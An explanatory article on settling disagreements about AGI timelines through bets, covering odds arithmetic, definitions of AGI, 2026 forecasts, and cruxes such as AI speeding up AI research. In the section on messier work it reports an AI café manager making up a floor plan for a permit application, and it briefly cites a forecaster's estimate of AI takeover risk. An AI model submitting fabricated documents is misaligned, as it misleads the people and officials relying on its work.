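# Betting on AGI within seven years, and other ways to settle disagreements about AI timelines

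## What a bet on AGI within seven years would test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Predictions of when it will be built are called timelines, and they usually give a probability for each date. Some forecasters think AGI is more likely than not within seven years, while others put the chance below one in a thousand. When two people differ by that much, one of them often suggests a bet, since betting requires both sides to write down what event they mean and by what date, and makes the loser pay.

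Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, discussed such a bet in a thread that began on 23 October 2025. Yarrow Bouchard, a Canadian writer skeptical of near-term AGI, wrote that many people in the movement seemed to put the chance of AGI within seven years at 50% or more. She put it at significantly less than 0.1%. Another reader asked whether she would bet on it. She replied that in principle she would gladly accept terms under which someone paid her on 1 January 2033 if AGI did not exist by then, and she paid them if it did. But she could not see why anybody would take the other side: "There's only downside for them." Nobody proposed stakes or odds, and the thread did not lead to a bet.

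Bouchard had already written a week earlier, in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), that she thought AGI by that date was less likely than Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, winning the US presidency. On 8 November, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), she again put the probability at "significantly less" than 1 in 1,000, this time for the period to the end of 2032. In a later comment, she put it at much less than 0.01% for the next decade. So 0.1% is a generous upper bound on her estimate.

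### Stakes, odds and the break-even probability

Each side of a bet puts up a stake, and the winner takes both. Suppose Bouchard stakes $900 that nobody will build AGI by the deadline, and a reader with a short timeline stakes $100 that somebody will, so the odds against AGI are 9:1. The reader's break-even probability is the chance of AGI at which the reader's expected gain is zero. It equals the reader's stake divided by the total staked, which is 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than that should expect to make money on the reader's side, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should prefer Bouchard's.

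A reader who puts the chance of AGI within seven years at 50% expects to gain 0.5 × $900 − 0.5 × $100 = $400. Bouchard, who puts it at 0.1%, expects to gain 0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $900 = $99. Both have a reason to take the bet, though they cannot both be well calibrated.

The odds are fair to a person when the break-even probability matches that person's own estimate. For someone at 50% the fair odds are 1:1, and for someone at 0.1% they are 999:1. Any odds between those two offer both sides an expected gain. With $1,000 on the table in total, the possibilities look like this:

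| Odds against AGI | Long-timeline stake | Short-timeline stake | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 50% | Expected gain at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $500 | $500 | 50% | $0 | $499 |
| 9:1 | $900 | $100 | 10% | $400 | $99 |
| 99:1 | $990 | $10 | 1% | $490 | $9 |
| 999:1 | $999 | $1 | 0.1% | $499 | $0 |

In every row, the two expected gains add up to $499, which is the total stake multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities, $1,000 × (0.5 − 0.001). The odds only determine how the two sides split that sum. At odds of just under 3:1, each side would expect to gain about $250.

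On paper, then, this was one of the easier bets in the world to arrange. Why did nobody make it?

The arithmetic is based on the assumptions that the loser will pay, that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in either outcome, and that both people will recognize AGI. The forum exchange raised problems with collecting payment and with what the short-timeline side stood to gain. Bouchard's remark about "only downside" probably refers to the worth of the winnings, since a person who expects AGI to upend the economy may expect to have little use for a few hundred dollars afterwards. She knew of the usual solution, in which the skeptic pays at the start and is repaid with a premium if AGI has not arrived, but she would not do it. A seven-year loan to a stranger in another country, with no means of compelling repayment, looked to her like a cash gift. She also had a low opinion of Long Bets,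 a site where both sides pay in advance and the winnings go to charity, because it tied up the money for years and, in her view, made a bet largely symbolic.

One of her correspondents wondered whether a trusted third person who knew both bettors could solve the payment problem. Another suggestion was to bet on something nearer, such as whether the trend published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, would stop or speed up. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete at a stated success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person takes. Bouchard answered that this number was "practically meaningless" as a sign of progress toward AGI. She gave more weight to whether AI assistants speed up working programmers, though she thought this was such a low bar that failing it would be strong evidence against AI being near human level, while clearing it would be only weak evidence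 in favor. A bet on METR's trend would have had a clear winner, but it would not have tested what she and her readers disagreed about.

By July 2026 she had softened a little. In *Invitation for bets* she still calls a bet on AGI within five to ten years pointless, but offers to take one "for the heck of it", for small sums paid to a charity of the winner's choice. She thinks larger sums raise too many practical and legal problems. A small bet can put a disagreement on record, but it gives neither side much of the expected gain in the table.

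### Why AGI needs a definition before anyone can bet

Payment problems can be partly solved, but there is no solution if the two sides of a bet mean different things by "AGI", because they may not find out until the day of settlement that they never disagreed, or that they disagree about who won.

Bouchard sets a demanding standard for AGI. The system must think, plan, learn and solve problems as people do. It must also learn from as few examples as a person needs, work at least as reliably, adapt at least as well to unfamiliar problems, and be at least as good at producing new ideas. An AI that did most office work superbly after training on millions of examples would not qualify. A reader who gives AGI a 50% chance may have that kind of AI in mind, and might give Bouchard's version only 5%. The reader's fair odds would then be 19:1 against. The two could still bet, but the terms would be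 much less attractive to Bouchard than she might have expected from someone who said 50%.

Vague wording also affects the two sides unequally. In a separate discussion of Bouchard's forecasts, another forum user pointed out that the risk of a wrong verdict matters most for the person betting at very low probabilities. Suppose a judge reaches the wrong verdict 2% of the time, whether or not AGI arrives. Someone who puts the probability of AGI at 50% has the same chance of losing as before, because the errors cancel out. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the chance of losing rises to 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the risk of a bad ruling. Her fair odds fall from 999:1 to about 47:1.

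Three definitions show how far the choice matters.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The definition excludes manual work, allows the AI to fail at one job in ten, and depends on what the AI could do, whether or not anyone employs it. His numbers imply a chance of a little under 50% by Bouchard's deadline of January 2033, so he would be a plausible counterparty if she accepted his definition.

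Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A second question covers a "weakly general" system and has easier criteria. In 2026 the central forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, with roughly 1,800 people forecasting on each. The choice of criteria thus changed the forecast by about three years. Both questions set thresholds of capability, and the harder one includes robotics. An AI that could do every desk job in the country might therefore not count as general if it couldn't control a robot well enough.

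Under a third definition, AGI has arrived when an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. This definition covers only one occupation. It also compares the two workforces as a whole, so a very large number of fast, cheap AI researchers might meet it even if each had weaknesses that no human colleague shares.

None of these three events guarantees either of the others. A forecaster might expect companies to prefer AI researchers by 2029, because research on software suits AI unusually well. She might expect AI to be capable of 90% of knowledge work only in 2034, because many jobs depend on context that no one has written down, and the Metaculus criteria to be met only in 2036, because robotics will lag. These dates are consistent, but with a deadline of January 2033, she would bet on AGI under the company definition and against it under the other two. Another forecaster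 could expect the Metaculus criteria to be met before AI can do 90% of knowledge work, because a system can pass a set of thresholds well before it can do most office jobs.

Surveys of experts show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The dates are 69 years apart, although most readers would think the two phrases describe the same event. Framing the question differently can also move the estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. A bettor who quotes "the expert view" on AGI should say which of these estimates they mean.

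The disagreement is only partly about definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions after they have agreed on a definition. Much of Bouchard's disagreement would also remain if the definition were settled. In *Invitation for bets*, she is also willing to bet against any significant automation of labor by current kinds of AI in the near term, which is a claim about the economy and does not depend on her strict idea of general intelligence.

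### Existing, being shown, and changing the economy

Even if a bet defines the system, its outcome could still depend on whether it refers to when the capability first exists, when someone demonstrates it in public, or when it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they list confusion between these as one source of apparent disagreement.

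Suppose a company finishes a system in November 2032 that meets whatever definition the bettors chose. It tests the system privately over the winter and announces it in March 2033. Large employers start to replace staff with it in 2037. If the bet asks whether AGI existed on 1 January 2033, the short-timeline side wins, although neither side could know it that day. If the bet requires a public announcement, as the Metaculus question does, the long-timeline side wins by less than three months. If the bet depends on employment figures, the long-timeline side wins by at least four years.

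The delay between AI being able to do most jobs and being used to do them could be long. Alexander calls it the diffusion gap, defined as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. *My AI Opinions* puts a 25% chance on a gap under three years and a 50% chance on one under ten. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far and might help install itself, but regulation could slow it down. Adding his middle estimates together is crude, but it puts the economic change in the 2040s, about a decade after the capability. He thinks AI will more likely than not outdo the greatest human experts in most fields before human-level AI has finished spreading. A person with his views could sensibly bet on AGI by the mid-2030s and against a transformed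 job market by the same date.

Each moment has a weakness as a basis for settling the bet. The moment AGI exists is closest to what most people argue about, but it is the hardest to check from outside. This problem is worst for the company definition. Sarma and colleagues judge that the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI has automated their own research, and that outsiders would infer it far less reliably from indirect signs. Public demonstrations are easier to judge, but a company can choose their timing or withhold them. Economic effects show up in official statistics, but a bet on them also tests a forecast about regulation and business habits.

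Changing a verb can change which event settles a bet. In 2025 Bouchard discussed whether AGI would be "created" by 2033, but her 2026 offer is about whether it will be "deployed". If a laboratory built AGI in 2032 and kept it private until 2034, she would lose a bet that used the earlier wording but win one that used the later wording.

Someone who still wants to bet has several choices to make, and the order matters because each depends on the ones before it.

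1. Write the event as a single sentence, with a definition of the system, a date, and a verb that makes plain whether it must exist, be shown publicly or have some effect on the economy.
2. Have each side give a probability for that exact sentence. If the numbers now nearly agree, the dispute was about the word "AGI", and there is nothing to bet on.
3. If a gap remains, find out what causes it, and ask whether the result of a bet would change either person's mind or is worth the trouble for the money alone.
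4. Choose odds between the two probabilities, allowing for a mistaken verdict and for what the winnings would be worth, and agree on who holds the money and how the loser pays.
5. Name the evidence that will decide the matter, whether a test, a task or a published statistic, and the person who will judge it.
6. Where no terms satisfy both sides, look for another way to put the disagreement to the test, such as an investment or a series of forecasts that come due sooner.

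## Why forecasters disagree about AGI by about 2030

Two people can agree on what AGI means and still expect it decades apart. To find out why, they have to identify their cruxes, the questions whose answers would substantially change at least one side's forecast. Four cruxes came up repeatedly in late 2026. Does AI's success on tidy software tasks predict success at real work? Is AI already speeding up AI research? Does skill at mathematics and programming carry over to jobs where no computer can check the answer? Will a shortage of computing power, or the slowness of organizations, hold AI back even if everything else goes well?

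### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then, within about a year, becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every mental task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This milestone is roughly the company definition from the previous section, in which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

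Three months earlier, the group had described its timelines as almost unchanged. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were then forecasting an easier milestone, AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening by November 2027, Brendan Halstead by January 2029 and Eli Lifland by January 2030. Lifland left a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Their forecasts changed in November mainly because of a report by METR on the pace of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

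Paul Christiano helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in the same period was closer to 10% than 1%. In March he had written only that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. The podcast host Rob Wiblin quotes that March remark in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode he recorded in July. By then, Wiblin's own forecast was about a year earlier than it had been in January.

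Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought some of these people were overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI #194* he told readers to be ready for a wild 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

In a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosive improvement in AI within three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

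| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones | 50% before 2029 (August) | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | The same | Median about 2030 | Median 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | – | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One to four years fits the trends (March) | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
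| Wiblin | Full automation of AI research | "Pretty shocked" if in 2027 (January) | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 (July) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | – | Median November 2030 (October) |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | – | 50% by 2034 |
| Erdil | Full automation | – | Median 2040 |

Two of these rows may already be out of date. The Metaculus figure comes from 26 October, ten days before METR published its report, and had a wide range, from March 2028 to October 2036. Scott Alexander also wrote *My AI Opinions* before the report. In it, he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his own date about three years earlier, so Alexander may no longer hold to 2034.

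The shortest forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project makes this assumption, as does Christiano in his one-in-three estimate. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this autumn for a worldwide voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to some milestone in 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into a later year. Her chance of winning an ordinary bet on 2027 is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so she would be right to refuse an even-money bet even though she thinks the milestone is likely if nobody slows down.

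Everyone in the table gives estimates far above Yarrow Bouchard's 0.1%. Even Erdil gives at least a hundred times that probability to a more extreme event over a shorter period.

### Do time horizons predict real work?

METR uses software tasks to estimate time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. According to Wiblin, the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, up from 3.3. Many short timelines began as extrapolations of this trend to tasks that take people months or years.

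The horizon is much shorter if the AI has to be reliable. In early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about an hour and a half, according to a summary of METR's figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). The ratio between the two has stayed roughly constant as both have grown. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate.

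Wiblin gives other reasons to be careful with the curve. The tasks are cleanly specified software work, which is probably what AI does best. METR's human times come from people who were new to the code, and someone who worked on it every day might need a tenth as long. METR's rule of thumb is that, at the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Retrying doesn't help with that last third, and a company can't replace its staff with an AI that never completes a third of their work.

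Critics of the curve had little to put in its place until this autumn, when OpenAI and Google released figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these figures with the forecasts. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous, because he raised it to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

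This gap is less of a problem for short timelines than its size suggests. METR already expected experts to be up to ten times faster than the people in its sample, so much of the gap may only reflect whose time was measured. The whole factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, at one doubling every four months, it trails the benchmark by about 20 months, which would move a forecast from 2027 to 2029 but not to 2045.

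Naam's more damaging claim is that between June and October the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the benchmark will be a poor guide to any date. But four months is a short period, and people tend to hand over harder and vaguer jobs as their tools improve, which would hide some of the progress. The evidence is too weak to move a forecast by many years, but it is a good reason to distrust dates taken straight from METR's curve.

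Short timelines no longer rest on that curve alone. In August Lifland and colleagues complained that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest model assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace the programmers. The uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so AI would reach that point in May 2028.

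The inputs are uncertain. In a METR study, AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks the true figure is higher because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from 2 but doubling every ten months instead of every five moves it to early 2030.

The figures from inside OpenAI would test the two views more fairly, if the company keeps publishing them on the same basis. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach about three hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about one hour if it doubled every seven months. Someone who trusts the benchmark trend should expect three hours or more, and someone who agrees with Naam should expect an hour or less.

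### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

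The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

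As of July, Anthropic's index had jumped with Mythos, a very large new model, and then seemed to return to its old slope. Wiblin thought the model's size might account for the whole jump, but added that another acceleration would be a big deal. Anthropic has since finished training several stronger models that it has not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump no longer fits the graph once these models' scores are included.

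AI progress could still speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That was a change in how people built AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of that speed-up today, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

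Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 1.3. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that *AI 2027* had AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. A speedup of 1.7 therefore puts the world ahead of the scenario, by five months on the group's estimate, while 1.3 puts it behind. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

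Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

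Employees are less cautious. Those who use the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reported. People often overestimate how much AI increases their productivity. In a spring survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who had past findings of such overestimates in mind, gave the lowest answers of any group.

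Lifland and colleagues use the same material to estimate in several ways when AI will become a superhuman researcher. A straight line through recent progress gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's record of how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own speed-up give mid-2028. Most of the inputs come from one company, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

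To a skeptic, all this looks like one company catching up with its rivals. Naam interprets Anthropic's public record this way, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR also learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. This is a reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, because an AI that replaced a company's researchers would have to come up with new ideas itself. It is not a reason to doubt today's speed-up, since an assistant can double a team's pace without inventing anything.

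A year should be long enough to distinguish between the two views. Benjamin Todd, who founded the advice organization 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. If he is right, Google and OpenAI should report speed-ups of at least two times by then, and AI working alone should be able to invent training methods as good as people's. Skeptics should expect Anthropic's rate to move back toward the 1.4 that METR found across the industry, and people to keep inventing the best new methods.

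Anthropic has also promised to declare when AI has "dramatically accelerated" its progress, meaning that AI has doubled the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much. But outsiders would learn little from an announcement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already passed that threshold.

### Does skill at mathematics carry over to messier work?

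In July Wiblin said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not come. His best example of AI mathematics was OpenAI's disproof, in May, of a conjecture in geometry known as the unit distance problem. Christiano judged that AI produced more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had, in a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

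Companies now train AI by letting a model attempt a problem many times, having a computer check each attempt, and reinforcing whatever worked. This method works well for mathematics and code. It works much less well for running a café, where the effect of a decision may take weeks to appear and nobody may ever know whether another decision would have been better.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, tested this with a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, Wiblin reports, but it also made up a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The odd purchases and the lack of any long-term plan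 are stronger evidence than the losses, since most new cafés run by people fail too.

AI models show the same weakness on longer office tasks. On short, well-defined ones, AI graders preferred a professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But on AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of work in fields such as product management, the model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Wiblin gathered these results in July, before several stronger models came out, so today's scores are probably higher.

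AI is clearly improving at both kinds of work. Nobody knows whether it is improving faster at one than at the other, because no common scale exists for comparing a proof with a well-run shop. More training of the current kind may be enough for AGI if the gap is closing, but if it is widening, AI could surpass every living mathematician and still be unable to do most office jobs.

Kokotajlo responds that AI only has to automate AI research, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, will then disappear quickly. The disagreement then depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like running a business. Christiano thinks it is a lot like mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power.

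The best evidence on this comes from an experiment at Anthropic. The company took decisions its researchers had made about which direction to pursue, and had AI judge whether Mythos would have chosen better. Mythos suggested something better 64% of the time when the researchers said they had chosen badly, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. A model that can improve on one in five of an expert's good decisions is valuable, but not good enough to run the laboratory. The result is also several months old, and how fast that 20% is rising matters more than the figure itself.

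Further successes in mathematics won't settle this, because both sides expect them, and neither will several other feats. Even Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, told Patel he expects that within a year AI will beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If skills carry over, then by the end of 2027 an AI-run shop should be making a steady profit against human competitors, and the best models should finish most of the month-long tasks on AA-Briefcase. If they don't, owners should still have to rescue their AI-run shops, and the models should do many parts of an office job well but rarely the whole job.

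### Will computing power or slow adoption hold AI back?

Even a laboratory staffed by brilliant AI researchers would have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. Suppose researchers spend a share *s* of their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else *L* times as fast. Research overall then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *L*), which can never exceed 1 / *s*.

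Suppose Anthropic's employees are right, so that *L* is 12, and that AI caused the whole doubling in pace. The formula then gives a waiting share of about 45%, so even infinitely fast researchers could raise the speed-up only from 2 to 2.2. If the employees are exaggerating and the true figure is 3, the waiting share is 25% and the ceiling is 4. AI therefore has more room to help later if it has helped each researcher less so far. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since better researchers would also choose better experiments and get more out of each chip.

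Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into steps. Better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if every step is strong enough. He thinks METR's finding rules out the most severe view of the computing bottleneck, because research has already sped up about twofold without hitting it. But he always thought it more plausible that the bottleneck would begin to slow research later, and the report does not rule that out. He therefore substantially changed his estimate of when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that an explosion follows.

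METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Erdil's main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano is also about bottlenecks. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude without more chips and data.

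Some historical evidence supports the doubters. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. He also expects the supply of chips to become a problem for everybody around 2030. Until then, AI companies can expand faster than chip production by taking chips that would otherwise go into phones and games consoles, but eventually they will be using a huge share of the total. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress could slow for years. This is one reason a forecaster can give AGI a good chance of arriving by 2030 and still put substantial probability on the late 2030s or beyond.

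The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a different kind of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but argue that this will take decades because people and organizations change slowly. They recommend using the time to make society more resilient to AI's risks. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander mentions their view as one reason he keeps some probability for AGI after 2045.

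Slow adoption would not contradict the claim that an AI company might prefer AI researchers to human ones by the end of 2027. A company needs no regulator's permission to use its own models, and it has a strong incentive to reorganize around them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree much more with people who expect the rest of the economy to follow within a year or two. Those people can point to sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, and the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew at an annualized rate of 700% over the first half of 2026. But revenue does not measure how much of anyone's job AI has taken over, and a firm can buy a lot of AI before it changes how it works.

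If computing power is the limit, Anthropic's progress at the end of 2027 should still be no more than about two to four times its old rate, however capable its models have become. For Kokotajlo's forecast to hold, it must be well above that and still rising. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most firms should by then be using much better AI with largely the same jobs and procedures as today. If adoption is rapid, firms should be handing whole jobs to AI, beyond the software industry and in large enough numbers to show up in employment figures.

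## Deciding whether a bet is worth making

Whether two people who disagree about AGI should bet on it depends on what they want from the bet. They might want to make money, show that they believe what they say, make a vague claim precise, leave a public record, or inform onlookers. A stake that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

### What a bet is for

Someone betting for money needs a stake big enough to make up for the time spent agreeing on terms and the years of waiting. In a 2026 bet on whether the US economy will grow explosively by the end of 2033, the five bettors staked between $10,000 and $200,000 each, according to their summary of the terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Many bets on AI are far smaller. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, posted in April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who then doubted short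 timelines, offered to bet up to $1,000 against rapid progress. One reader objected that anyone who took the longer version and won would earn 33% after eight years, which is less than 4% a year, and expected an index fund to do better.

A bet made to show sincerity needs a stake that would hurt to lose, but the bettor needn't gain anything by winning. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, the television host Joe Scarborough attacked Nate Silver, a forecaster who thought Barack Obama would probably win. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet for charity and then doubled it. HuffPost (2012) reported that he wanted Scarborough to "put some integrity behind it". Scarborough proposed instead that both of them give to the Red Cross whatever happened, which would have shown nothing about how confident either man was.

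Even a tiny stake is enough to make two sides state a claim precisely, because they do so while drafting the terms. The growth bet, for example, needed two extra clauses that would have been necessary even if the stake were one dollar. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on 14 August. The next day he posted a clause so that an ordinary recovery from a recession wouldn't count as explosive growth, and William MacAskill, a philosopher on the other side, posted one to keep AI systems out of the population figures.

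A small stake is also enough for a public record, as long as the names, the wording and the date are public. In 2023 Barnett and the economist Bryan Caplan bet on whether world output would grow explosively before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, with both amounts indexed to the stock market. Neither is likely to care much about the money by then, but anyone can read what each man expected in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan's announcement on his blog, Bet On It.

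Informing onlookers is harder, because they can learn from a private bet only which side of the agreed odds each person is on. The growth bettors call 20% the "implied probability" of explosive growth, since the odds are 4:1, but none of them has to believe that number. Moll might think the chance is 15% or 0.1%, and MacAskill might think it is 25% or 90%. Bettors can tell onlookers much more, for free, by publishing their own probabilities next to the terms.

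A market with many traders produces a single number, but traders do only as much research as the market pays them for. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, on Overcoming Bias, where he defends a market that attracted little information because it offered little money for it. A few hundred dollars is too little to pay anyone to study the supply of chips.

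### The case for betting

The best-known defense of betting came out of Silver's offer to Scarborough. The New York Times published Silver's forecasts, and its public editor thought the offer inappropriate. In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied, "Overall, I am for betting because I am against bullshit." He called the bet "a just tax, tribute paid by the bullshitters to those with genuine knowledge." He reasoned that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who believes the claim, so willingness to bet is a sign of honesty.

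Tabarrok also suggested a stricter test. Forecasters who believe their own probabilities should be willing to take either side of a bet at the corresponding odds, and could toss a coin to decide which. This test works for an election but not for AGI, because even a sincere forecaster may prefer the side that pays out while money is still useful.

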